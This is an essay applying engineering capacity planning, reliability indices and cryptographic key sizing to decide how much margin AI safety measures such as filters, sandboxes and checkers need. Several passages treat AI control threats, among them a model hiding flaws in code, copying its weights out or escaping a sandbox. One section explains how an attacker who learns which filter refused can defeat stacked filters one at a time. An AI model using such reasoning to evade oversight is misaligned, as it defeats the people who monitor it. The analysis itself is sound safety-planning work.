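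Few ordinary facilities need enough capacity for the 99th percentile of demand. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that loses $250 a year for each kilowatt it is short and $100 for each idle kilowatt. On those costs alone, under the newsvendor rule it should build for the 71st percentile. The company can usually cover a shortage by buying power from its neighbours. *Capital Investment Planning*, a thesis on when firms should expand, describes a similar rule for chemical plants, where the best size also depends on the probability that demand will exceed it.

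Safety measures fit the rule badly in one respect. It charges for every unit of shortfall, so being 100 hours short costs 100 times as much as being one hour short. But if a model hides a dangerous flaw in a program, the harm may be the same whether the checker fell short by one hour or by a hundred. An extra hour of capacity then helps only if the load would have landed in exactly that hour. The company should keep adding hours until

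L × f(Q) = c

where L is the cost of a failure, c is the cost of one more hour of capacity, and f(Q) is the probability that the load falls within that hour. On the bell curve above, f is about 0.00025 at 152 hours, so building that far is worthwhile only if a failure costs about 4,000 times as much as one more hour of capacity. For a flaw that crashes a website for an afternoon, it probably doesn't. For one that lets a model copy its own weights to an outside server, it very likely does.

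### How far ahead to build

The newsvendor starts afresh each day, but a company with growing demand has to keep adding capacity, and the size of each addition affects when the next is needed. Manne (1961), in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*, asked how much spare capacity to build into a new pipeline, steel plant or highway. Building big saves money because one large plant costs less than two half-sized ones, but the money spent on capacity that will stand idle for ten years could have earned interest instead.

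In Manne's simplest case, demand grows by the same amount each year and the company always builds enough to meet it. Let t be the number of years of growth that each addition covers. Its cost is k × t^a, where k is a constant and a is less than 1. If a is 0.7, a plant twice as large costs only 62 percent more. After t years, the company is back where it started and faces the same series of costs again. With a discount rate of r, the total cost C in today's money is therefore

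C = k × t^a + e^(−rt) × C

which gives

C = k × t^a / (1 − e^(−rt))

To find the lowest cost, suppose the company makes t slightly longer. The top of the fraction grows at the proportional rate a/t and the bottom at r/(e^(rt) − 1). C stops falling when the two rates are equal, so

a = rt / (e^(rt) − 1)

When a is 0.7 and the discount rate is 10 percent, the best interval is 6.8 years. At a discount rate of 15 percent it is 4.5 years, because waiting saves more.

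The engineer de Neufville, who teaches this model at MIT, stresses that the optimum is flat, meaning that intervals near it cost little more. At the 10 percent rate, the formula shows that building every 4 years costs 3 percent more than the optimum, every 10 years 2 percent more, every 20 years 21 percent more, and every year 35 percent more. But these figures assume that growth never stops. If it does, a planner who built 20 years ahead is left with unused capacity, as at Mirabel.

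Manne also let demand vary randomly around its trend and found that uncertainty makes larger additions worthwhile. *Capacity expansion under stochastic demands* (1992) extends the result, showing that a planner can treat uncertain growth as steady growth with a lower discount rate, where the reduction is roughly proportional to the uncertainty. The rate is lower because the next addition may be needed early or late, and needing it early raises its present cost more than needing it equally late reduces it. If uncertainty lowers the effective rate from 10 percent to 8, the best interval between additions rises from 6.8 years to 8.4.

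Pindyck reaches the opposite conclusion in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*. He argues that a firm should hold much less capacity when it can't get its money back and doesn't know future demand, because waiting keeps open the option of not building at all.

Much of the disagreement depends on how long construction takes. In Bar-Ilan and colleagues' model, greater uncertainty made an electricity company with a construction time of one year start about a year later and build larger plants. When construction took eight years, uncertainty hardly changed the plan, and if anything the company started slightly earlier. A firm that can build quickly can wait for demand to appear, but one that needs eight years might run short of capacity. A safety measure that takes four months to build is closer to the slow power station when time horizons double every 3.6 months,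 because they more than double before it is finished.

Manne's formula needs two changes before it can give sensible results for AI. The first is to measure growth in doublings, because time horizons rise by roughly equal numbers of doublings each year rather than by equal amounts. The formula could then apply if the cost of a checker depends in the same way on how many doublings it must withstand, but nobody has established that it does. Even if it did, an interval of 6.8 years would mean building for more than 22 doublings, or a time horizon millions of times the present one.

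The second change is to assume that safety techniques improve, so the same protection costs less next year. This makes the answer more reasonable. De Neufville points out that such learning adds to the effect of the discount rate. If the cost of a given level of protection halves every year, the effective rate rises from 10 percent to about 79 percent, and the best interval falls to ten months, or just under three doublings. The halving rate is invented, but it is fairly safe to say that the faster safety techniques improve, the less sense it makes to buy several years of margin in advance.

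### What excess protection costs in AI

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) provides the best public figures on the drawbacks of a safety measure, in this case Anthropic's filters for Claude. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, even after the researchers had reduced this overhead by basing the filters on a smaller model than before.

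On that sample, 0.38 points is a net 19 extra refusals, too few to estimate the rate precisely. But if a company has 10 million conversations a day and spends $1 billion a year on computation for them, then at the measured rates the filters would cause 38,000 extra refusals a day and add $237 million a year in computation costs. If each refusal costs the user $5 in lost time, that adds another $69 million a year, which would not appear in the company's accounts. The total is about $306 million a year.

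Whether that is too much depends on what the filters prevent. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the filters pay for themselves by lowering its yearly chance by 0.3 percentage points. A company can at least debate whether its filter lowers the chance by that much.

The overhead of a safeguard can also fall quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four generations of these filters, including a reimplementation of the 2025 design. The newest resisted attacks best and used computation most efficiently, with refusal rates the paper calls acceptable. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple program that reads the model's internal activity, and its second stage uses more powerful classifiers. To illustrate the saving with invented numbers, if the first stage adds 1 percent to the computation for every conversation and passes 5 percent of conversations to a second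 stage that adds 24 percent, the average overhead is only 2.2 percent.

The harm from delay is harder to estimate. If a company holds back a new model for two months to finish a stronger sandbox, and its models follow the trend in time horizons, its customers spend those months using a model with a time horizon about a third shorter than they could have had. Most of them lose little, but the loss might be larger for a hospital that would have used the new model to find errors in its prescriptions, and nobody will ever identify the patients affected. Victims of excess caution are often harder to find than victims of an accident, so they are easy to leave out of the calculation.

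In May 2025 Anthropic chose to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections in its safety policy against people using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and against capable criminals or other non-state groups stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections. The company had started preparing them earlier, when it judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them but that a model in the near future might (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

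For a yes-or-no choice like this one, the newsvendor rule becomes a threshold. If p is the chance that the model needs the protections, leaving them off has an expected cost of p × Cu and turning them on has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Co. Turning them on is better when

p > Co / (Cu + Co)

If too little protection is 99 times as bad as too much, stronger protection is justified whenever the chance of needing it is above 1 percent. Anthropic published no such calculation, but a company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability will find it hard to argue that the chance is below 1 percent.

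Anthropic also limited how much it would lose if the protections proved unnecessary. The filters target extended help with making weapons and don't try to block single facts that anyone can look up. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, and it expected to learn from running them early. One of more than 100 security controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and to set it up the company had to find out where its data was going. A company can loosen a filter the same afternoon it decides to, but the Supply System had no comparable way to reverse course. A reactor that is 65 percent complete produces no electricity and still has to be paid for.

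### When nobody agrees on the probability

Both versions of the rule need a probability, and experts have not agreed on one for the worst harms. Suppose one expert thinks the $306 million filter would cut the yearly chance of the $100 billion attack by 5 percentage points, and another thinks it would cut it by 0.1 points. The filter is worth its cost under the first estimate but not the second. The company has to decide without any record of such attacks that could settle the disagreement.

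The rule does even worse if the harm has no upper limit. As Cu grows, the percentile to build for approaches 100, and on either of the forecast curves above, no finite capacity covers the 100th percentile. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any design that leaves some chance of it is infinitely bad, so the rule ranks a good sandbox no higher than a poor one. Taking the infinite loss literally implies refusing to build the model at all, a view some people hold.

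One reply is precaution, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody knows the odds. *Capital Investment Planning* describes a version of this by Coleman and York, who studied plants whose sales would stop growing at an unknown date. They suggest designing the best plant for each possible date and then choosing the one with the smallest maximum loss. The thesis describes this approach as better suited to facing a conscious opponent, as anyone defending a filter against attackers does. On the invented figures, the worst loss is $306 million with the filter and $100 billion without it, so precaution favours the filter even if people disagree about the probability.

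That comparison assumes that the filter always works. If it can fail, the worst outcome is a $100 billion attack with or without it, and a rule that considers only worst outcomes gives no reason to pay for it. Anyone defending the filter then has to argue that it makes the attack less likely, which again requires estimating probabilities, if only roughly.

Precaution also depends on which disaster the planner has in mind. Bonneville argued for the reactors as a precaution against blackouts and power rationing, and a few unnecessary reactors may well have seemed the lesser evil. It gave much less thought to the possibility that the reactors themselves would be the disaster.

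The other reply is that heavy burdens on careful developers help careless ones. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse AI models, 600 on a careful company's model and 400 on a careless competitor's. The careful company's filter stops 95 percent and the competitor's stops half, so 30 attempts get through on the careful company's model and 200 on the competitor's, 230 in total. If the careful company improves its filter to stop 99 percent, the total falls to 206. But if the stricter filter drives about 50 attempts to the competitor, the total returns to about 230, and if it drives away more, the stricter filter does net harm. This worry is one reason some developers make parts of their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do.

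The arithmetic is right for attackers, but most of the customers who leave over refusals are harmless. Losing them costs the careful company money, and perhaps influence over how the industry behaves, but doesn't move any attacks to a competitor. The argument also holds only if a competitor's model is about as capable. A company that is several months ahead offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere, so its filter prevents more harm than the example suggests. And nearly every developer considers itself careful, so almost all of them could use this argument to avoid expensive protection.

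The argument that too much protection helps competitors is strongest when the burden is large. An extra refusal in every 260 conversations seems unlikely to drive many people to a competitor, and the cost of computation has already fallen. A six-month delay to every release would be a much larger burden, since a competitor's time horizons could triple in that time.

When a safety measure costs little and is easy to undo, and the harm it guards against would be severe and hard to undo, the case for precaution is stronger even without an agreed probability. This applies to most filters and probably to the early protections for Opus 4. It applies to fewer of the measures a company might spend several years' budget on in response to a frightening forecast. Before committing to a project that large, the company should look for its own equivalent of the conservation study that Bonneville held back,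 and have someone who doesn't want the larger project read it first.

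## Calculating the margin, with cryptographic keys as a test

After a company decides how much risk of falling short it will accept, it still has to work out how large to make its next safety measure. Structural engineers routinely do this for beams without knowing a beam's exact strength or the heaviest load it will carry.

### The reliability index

Suppose beams of a certain type can carry 150 tonnes on average, and the heaviest load such a beam meets in its lifetime averages 100 tonnes. The safety factor is 1.5. Both figures vary, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 15 tonnes for the beams and 20 tonnes for the loads. Engineers combine the four numbers in the reliability index, β:

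β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the denominator is √(15² + 20²), or 25 tonnes. The average margin is 50 tonnes, which makes β equal to 2. If capacity and load are independent and normally distributed, the load will exceed the capacity in 2.3 percent of cases.

This can't be determined from the safety factor of 1.5. With standard deviations of 5 tonnes each, β would be about 7 and failure would be practically impossible on paper. With standard deviations of 30 and 40 tonnes, β would be 1 and about 16 percent of the beams would fail.

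The index also shows how quickly growth reduces a margin. If the average load rises by 20 percent to 120 tonnes, β drops to 30 ÷ 25, or 1.2, and the chance of failure rises to 11.5 percent, five times what it was at 100 tonnes. Another 20 percent rise brings the average load to 144 tonnes and the chance of failure to about 40 percent, although the average beam would still hold the average load.

European building rules set a target index of about 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, or about 1 failure in 14,000. Our beams would need an average capacity of 195 tonnes to reach that target.

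An engineer who expects the load to grow can add growth as a separate item. The US Navy does this for the weight of its ships. A warship gets heavier over decades of service as shipyards fit new radars, weapons and cables that its designers cannot list in advance, so they reserve part of the weight the hull can safely carry as a service-life allowance. In the beam example, a 20-tonne allowance for growth raises the required capacity from 150 to 170 tonnes, and β stays at or above 2 until growth uses up the allowance.

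Recording the allowance separately shows how much of it remains. A company could do the same for a sandbox by deducting from its allowance each time it gives the model a new tool. But a fixed allowance, such as a set number of tonnes, is less suitable for AI capability, which has been doubling, than for a load that grows slowly.

### When the load keeps doubling

Let M be the margin factor, which is the capacity divided by today's load, and d the doubling time. The margin lasts for

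T = d × log₂(M)

where log₂(M) is the number of doublings that M contains. A factor of 8 contains three doublings, for instance. The table uses METR's old and new doubling times for time horizons.

| Margin factor | Lasts at 7 months per doubling | Lasts at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 24 months |

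Turning the formula round gives the factor needed for a chosen period:

M = 2^(T/d)

A safety measure meant to last two years must handle about 11 times today's load if the load doubles every 7 months, and about 102 times if it doubles every 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so an error in the growth rate matters much more than an error in today's load.

Under the first factor, a company whose model has a 12-hour time horizon would need a checker that can handle code from a model with a 129-hour horizon, or about three weeks of skilled work. Under the second, the checker would have to handle code from a model with a 1,219-hour horizon, or about seven months of work. Nobody has a good set of test tasks that long, so even a company that paid for such a checker couldn't test whether it was good enough. Lewis's objection also applies, since a task a hundred times as long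 isn't necessarily a hundred times as hard to check.

### Adding up the errors

These factors assume that the growth rate is known. Counting everything in doublings makes it easier to allow for error in that rate, because growth that multiplies the load then adds to it instead, and the reliability index works as it does for beams.

Take a forecast whose median is fourfold growth before the company can replace its checker, with a standard deviation of one doubling. Fourfold growth is two doublings. If the company wants to be covered in 99 percent of cases, it has to go 2.33 standard deviations above the median, so it needs 4.33 doublings, and

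2^4.33 ≈ 20

The checker has to withstand about 20 times today's load.

The company is also unsure how strong its checker is now and how capable its model is. If each of these estimates has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or 1.22 doublings, and the required factor rises from 20 to about 29. If three teams working separately each added their own 99 percent allowance and the company multiplied the results, the factor would be about 100, because they would be guarding against all three errors being at their worst at the same time.

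The smaller figure is right only if the errors are independent. Poor testing might lead a company both to overrate its checker and to underrate its model. If those two errors always occurred together, the factor would be about 39.

Planning further ahead requires a much larger margin. Over twice the period, the median growth is 16-fold. If the forecaster's only mistake is the growth rate, the error increases from one doubling to two, which puts the 99th percentile at about 400 times today's load.

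AI developers have too short a record to show whether calculations like these work, but cryptographers have a much longer one. Since the 1970s, they have been publishing estimates of how long a key will last against adversaries whose computing power has also grown exponentially.

### The standard that was five bits short

An encryption program scrambles a message using a secret number, the key. A 56-bit key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. If the method has no flaw, an attacker's best option is to try the keys one by one, which on average finds the right one halfway through. The load is the attacker's computing power and the capacity is the number of keys. Unlike capability scores, both are measured on a ratio scale, because twice as many keys take exactly twice as much work to search.

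The US government proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1975 and approved it in 1977, according to a history by the mathematician Landau. It had a 56-bit key. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* recounts that IBM had developed the method mainly for financial uses. Banks later used it for electronic transfers.

The government had considered how computing power would grow. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards, the agency responsible for DES, ran a workshop on how to design a machine that could recover DES keys, including presentations on how computer chips would improve. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that such a machine was already feasible and that its cost would fall quickly. The costs and times in this table come from *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, a guide by Lenstra and Verheul that first appeared in 2000. The last column is cost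 multiplied by time, since a machine half the size takes twice as long.

| Year | Machine | Cost | Time per key | Cost × time (million dollar-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's proposal | $20 million | 12 hours | 240 |
| 1980 | The same idea, corrected | $50 million | 2 days | 2,400 |
| 1993 | Michael Wiener's detailed design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 3.5 |
| 1998 | The first one in the table that anyone is known to have built | $130,000 | 112 hours | 15 |

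Diffie and Hellman were too pessimistic about 1977, by a factor of ten if the 1980 correction is right, but they were right that the cost of finding a key would fall. Between the 1980 and 1993 designs, it halved about every 17 months, close to the rate of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months.

Two companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built the 1998 machine, according to *DES Key Search Project*. Extrapolating from 1980, Lenstra and Verheul would have expected $130,000 to buy a machine that needed 4.6 hours per key. The real one took 24 times as long, which they attribute to its small scale, where doubling the budget would have quadrupled the speed. An error of that size could ruin the plan of a company sizing a checker, but in cryptography it amounts to less than five bits of key length.

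DES could have had those bits. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) worked backward from the key length they thought adequate in 1996 and arrived at 61 bits for 1975, which would have made recovering a key just too expensive at the time. By their standard, DES was five bits short when the government proposed it, and 19 bits short of what it needed to last 20 years. Their standard assumed attackers as rich as an intelligence agency. Lenstra and Verheul required only commercial security, and assumed that DES provided it until 1982, when its first five-year review was due.

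DES stayed in use after its margin ran out. In a foreword to the builders' book about the 1998 machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in DES equipment, and would persuade themselves that it was good enough. A margin therefore has to cover the years it takes to phase out the old measure, as well as the years its designers planned for.

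### RSA-129 and the growth nobody had counted

DES needs the same secret key at both ends. RSA, published in the late 1970s, lets anyone use a public number to encrypt a message that only the holder of a second, private number can decrypt. The public number is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages.

In 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in *Scientific American* under a headline that said it would take millions of years to break. His column offered $100 for solving a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, later known as RSA-129, as O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge* notes. Seventeen years later, in 1994, about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries solved it with an eight-month search on their computers. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes the calculation.

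Faster computers and the ability to pool hundreds of them over a network were part of the reason. But the volunteers also used a version of the quadratic sieve, a factoring method that did not exist in 1977. Lenstra and Verheul estimate that over 25 years better algorithms helped attackers about as much as better hardware did.

Two kinds of growth combine by adding their rates:

1/d = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂

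If hardware doubles an attacker's power every 18 months and algorithms do the same, the power doubles every nine months. Over 17 years, hardware alone would multiply it by about 2,600, and both together would multiply it by about 6.7 million. Designers who counted only hardware would have underestimated the attacker's power by a factor of about 2,600, even if they had forecast hardware perfectly.

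Training computation has a similar problem as a measure of AI capability, because it also leaves out better algorithms. A company adding up the sources of growth in its load should probably worry less about how precise each figure is than about whether it has missed a source.

### Two rules for the length of a key

By 1996 cryptographers had turned this experience into explicit rules. Blaze and colleagues started with the attacker's budget and asked what length of key each kind of attacker could break.

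| Attacker | Budget | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | At most $400 | 45–50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 75 bits |

At the time, US export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys, which a $400 chip could find in five hours. Longer keys cost almost nothing, but somebody with authority preferred weak ones. Some safety measures elsewhere are weak for the same reason.

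The agency's 75 bits covered only the present. Blaze and colleagues wanted data to stay secret for 20 years, because equipment and secrets both last a long time. With computing power doubling every 18 months, 20 years allows 240 ÷ 18, or 13.3, doublings. They rounded this up to 14 extra bits and recommended at least 90 in total. This is the same calculation as T = d × log₂(M), with the margin expressed in bits.

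Lenstra and Verheul gave a general formula for systems like DES, in which both ends share a key. A key that has to hold until year y needs at least

56 + (y − s) × (12/m + t/b) − log₂(v) bits

Here s is the last year in which the user would have trusted DES, m is the doubling time of computing power in months, and b is the number of years attackers' budgets take to double. The value of t is 1 if the user accounts for budget growth and 0 if not. The last term lowers the requirement slightly for encryption methods that run v times slower than DES, since they slow the attacker down too.

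The defaults are 1982 for s, 18 months for m, 10 years for b, and 1 for both t and v. The requirement then rises by 0.77 bits a year. For 2026 it is

56 + 44 × 0.77 ≈ 90 bits

Blaze and colleagues expected 90-bit keys to remain safe until about 2016, while Lenstra and Verheul's rule gives 2026. The two rules use the same doubling time and differ mostly in their starting standard of safety. Lenstra and Verheul start from the commercial security of DES in 1982, while Blaze and colleagues start from an intelligence agency's budget, which adds several bits to the required key length. Designers could cover the ten-year difference by adding eight bits to the key.

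They added far more than that. The standard that replaced DES has keys of at least 128 bits, which satisfy Lenstra and Verheul's formula until about 2075. The US standards agency NIST intends to keep approving methods of this kind with at least 128 bits of security, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026). This is the best example of sizing by formula, but the formula was only partly responsible. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that prudent designers already used keys two or three times as long as brute force required, in case someone found a shortcut.

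RSA keys need more extra bits for the same margin. Lenstra and Verheul's minimum length for RSA keys grows from 417 bits in 1982 to 2,236 in 2026, because attackers don't have to try every possibility and their algorithms keep improving. By Lenstra and Verheul's figures, doubling the attacker's work at present key lengths takes about 43 extra bits.

Lenstra and Verheul also warn that published attacks may not be the best anyone can do. When Wiener presented his 1993 design at a conference, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85 percent of the price. They tell this story partly for amusement, but a secret lead of five years would equal 3.3 doublings, or four more bits of key length. An AI company sizing a filter or a sandbox has the same problem with stronger models that other developers have not released.

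### When more bits do not help

Lenstra and Verheul say that "a single bright idea" could make their approach fail. In the 1980s, a new attack of this kind suddenly broke a family of systems based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about which items add up to a given total, and longer keys could not make them secure again.

They also left out quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. A large enough one would break RSA and the other public-key systems in their guide. For keys like those of DES and its successor, the best known quantum attack at most halves the effective length, so a 256-bit key would still be worth 128 bits. A quantum computer would therefore use up an ordinary margin in the public-key systems, but only half of a very generous margin in the others.

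Governments are therefore replacing public-key systems with new ones based on different mathematics. Under the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, the most important federal systems outside national security must use the new methods to set up keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. NIST will disallow the old systems entirely after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Purchases for national security systems have an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

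The deadlines come before any known machine can carry out the attack because, according to the order, adversaries may be storing encrypted data now to read later. If an office uses the old system until the end of 2030 for a file that must stay secret for 20 years, that system has to resist attack until the end of 2050. The margin must cover the time it takes to replace a measure plus the time during which its failure would still do harm. That second period may be close to zero for a filter but could be years for stolen model weights.

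AI has now directly added to the load on cryptography. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by unreleased Claude models, that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in this type of mathematics.

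Two days later, US agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies meant Anthropic's result, and the official advice on the new standards did not change. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a faster transition.

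This doesn't show that the new systems are failing. But Lenstra and Verheul's forecast for RSA assumed that mathematical progress would continue at its historical pace, with attacks becoming twice as efficient every 18 months. If AI shortened that to six months, a figure invented for illustration, a margin sized for 20 years would last about 10. Their rule includes a term for the pace of discovery, which most AI safety plans lack, but past records can't supply the right value for it now.

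### Why a bit is cheap, and whether anything in AI safety is like it

Cryptographers can tolerate errors that would be ruinous elsewhere because lengthening a key takes so little extra computation. A two-year margin must cover 3.4 doublings if the doubling time is 7 months, and 6.7 if it is 3.6 months. A key designer who didn't know which doubling time was right would add seven bits instead of four, without needing to settle the question.

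Someone who has the key uses it only once, so a longer key slows them slightly at most, while each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must search through. Blaze and colleagues say that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, although there are 3 × 10^26 times as many possible keys.

Lengthening a key multiplies an attacker's work only if there is no shortcut and a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one, as with a combination lock whose workings a burglar can't hear. Lenstra and Verheul describe computer networks that failed the second condition. Users chose passwords of up to 14 characters, but the software split each password into two halves and encrypted them separately. There are about 10^25 possible 14-character passwords made of letters and digits, but an attacker who can test each half separately needs only about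 7 trillion guesses.

Filters in front of an AI model multiply an attacker's work, as the bits of a key do, only if they fail independently and the attacker can't defeat them one at a time. If each of three filters independently lets through 1 percent of attempts, together they let through one in a million, and running all three costs only three times as much as running one. But an attacker who can tell which filter refused a request, and can adjust the request for that filter without making the others more likely to refuse it, needs only about 300 tries. The company can hide which filter refused, but it has less control over whether a disguise that gets past one filter also gets past the next, which is likely if all three are similar language models.

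A faster computer tries more keys per second, but each added bit still doubles its work, whereas a more skilled attacker weakens every filter. If the share of attempts that gets through each filter rises from 1 to 10 percent, three filters together let through one attempt in a thousand instead of one in a million.

The same happens to a monitor that watches a long attack. Every step gives it another chance to catch the model, and adding steps or filters helps a great deal. But the benefit depends on the chance of detection at each one, which falls as models become more capable.

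Oversight by a weaker model seems even less like a cryptographic key. As in the games that Engels and colleagues ran, the overseer has to become more capable to keep up with the model it oversees, and nobody has found a way to double an attacker's difficulty with a small, fixed amount of extra work. Alignment training doesn't even have a unit for measuring such an increase.

Encrypting a model's weights does have the property, since it is ordinary cryptography. It protects the weights on a disk but not while the model is running, because the computer then has to hold them in decrypted form. A sensible thief would go after the running machine or the people with access to it. Lenstra and Verheul say that in their experience nearly all failures of cryptographic systems came from badly designed procedures or poor passwords, and hardly any from keys that were too short.

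The most promising candidate is probably the computer-checked proof. If a model has to supply a formal proof that its code never sends data outside the company, a simple program can check every step without being as capable as the model that found the proof. The checker's work depends on the proof's length, and if the checker has no bugs, a more capable model is no better at getting a false step past it. A company could therefore use the same checker through many doublings of capability.

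This works only for requirements that people can write down exactly. "Never sends data outside the company" is hard to specify, because the proof covers only the channels that the engineers remembered to describe, and a clever model might find another. Nobody yet knows how to specify "Does not manipulate the staff". For most of the harms that AI developers worry about, a margin of 100 times today's load has to come from other measures, and nobody knows how to limit the resources those would need.

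## Building measures that can be strengthened later

A company that can't build a checker for 100 times today's load can build a smaller one and leave room to strengthen it. Engineers call this staged design. They spend a little more at the start to make later expansion possible, and put off the main expense until they know more about how the load is growing.

The extra spending buys a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a step later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can pay for the right to buy shares at a fixed price and not use it if the price falls. Similarly, a builder who pays for deeper foundations can add floors later but doesn't have to.

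### A parking garage with strong columns

de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, worked through this choice for a parking garage at a commercial centre in a growing region. Each level holds 200 cars. The owners forecast demand for 750 spaces in the first year and about 1,700 in the twentieth. A space in use earns $10,000 a year, and every space costs $2,000 a year to run, whether or not anyone parks in it. The land costs another $3.6 million a year.

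If the forecast were exactly right, the best garage would have six levels and be worth $6.24 million in today's money after all costs. But demand could be as much as 50 percent above or below the forecast. When de Neufville and colleagues simulated 2,000 possible futures, the six-level garage was worth only $2.87 million on average. A full garage can't take more cars, so its owners gain little from unexpectedly high demand, while low demand can cost them a great deal. A fixed garage with five levels was worth slightly more, averaging $2.94 million.

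The alternative is to build four levels on footings and columns strong enough to carry more. This adds 5 percent, or about $0.7 million, to the initial construction cost. The owners then add a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row. The table compares the two designs in millions of dollars, leaving out the most extreme simulated results.

| | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, strong columns |
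|---|---|---|
| **Initial construction** | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| **Average value** | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| **Worst outcome** | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| **Best outcome** | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The expandable garage is worth $2.18 million more on average than the fixed five-level one. By that comparison, the strong columns would have been worth buying even at four times the price.

The garage's owners can wait for two years of high demand because a full garage only loses them some income, but a checker that has been overloaded for two years may have let through many hidden flaws. Suppose a company can buy a strong sandbox now for $30 million, or a weaker one for $12 million that it can strengthen later for another $20 million. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will need the stronger one, the staged version costs 12 + 0.6 × 20, or $24 million, on average, which saves $6 million. But suppose also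 that if a needed extension comes too late, a model escapes and does $500 million of damage. Each percentage point in the chance that a needed extension is late then adds 0.6 × 0.01 × 500, or $3 million, to the expected cost, so the saving is gone once that chance reaches 2 percent.

The sandbox figures are all invented, but they show why a company should decide separately whether to provide for later expansion and whether to build less today. A garage built with six levels can still have columns strong enough to hold more. Similarly, a company that doubts it could extend its sandbox in time can buy the strong one now and still leave room to improve it.

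### The railway on Lisbon's bridge

The suspension bridge across the Tagus in Lisbon, now called the 25 de Abril Bridge, opened in 1966 with four road lanes and no trains. The Portuguese government had spent considerably more than a road bridge required, including on steel and access, so that a second deck could later carry a railway. Trains have used that deck since 30 June 1999, according to Monash University's *25 de Abril Bridge*, and the Californian broadcaster KQED reports 157 trains a day.

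The early spending made it practical to use the existing bridge, but engineers still had a great deal to do after those 33 years. *Tagus River Bridge* describes how they reinforced the structure and spun a second set of main cables while traffic kept crossing. Archinect's *Seismic analysis of a dual track railway addition* adds that they widened the road to six lanes and made new studies of wind, earthquakes and train vibration, including a new estimate of Lisbon's seismic activity. An AI company that leaves room for a stronger filter should likewise budget for new tests when it installs one, because the model and its users will have changed by then.

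Waiting also let engineers connect the tracks efficiently to the urban rail system, which the city designed long after the bridge opened. Engineers building a railway deck in 1966 would have had to guess where those connections would be.

### The Thames Barrier and the plan to 2100

London has to defend against a sea that is rising slowly and will keep rising for generations. Since the early 1980s, the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has kept out storm surges. Its designers allowed for sea-level rise up to 2030, and planners later concluded that it could serve until about 2070. Nobody knows how high the sea will be by the end of the century, so a replacement designed today could easily be too low or needlessly expensive.

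The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, leaves open several options for managing tidal flood risk. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) lists a new barrier, improvements to the existing one, and higher defences upstream and downstream. Planners call each option an adaptive pathway, and they can switch between pathways as evidence comes in.

The evidence comes from ten indicators, ranging from sea level and river flows to people and property, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It also watches for new climate projections, scientific guidance and government policy. The agency compares measured sea level with projections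 to work out when to raise the defences and when to build major works such as a new barrier, according to its five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The agency's *Aims and objectives* calls for a decision on the end-of-century option by 2040, faster preparation for that decision, and freedom to change the preferred option and the timetable.

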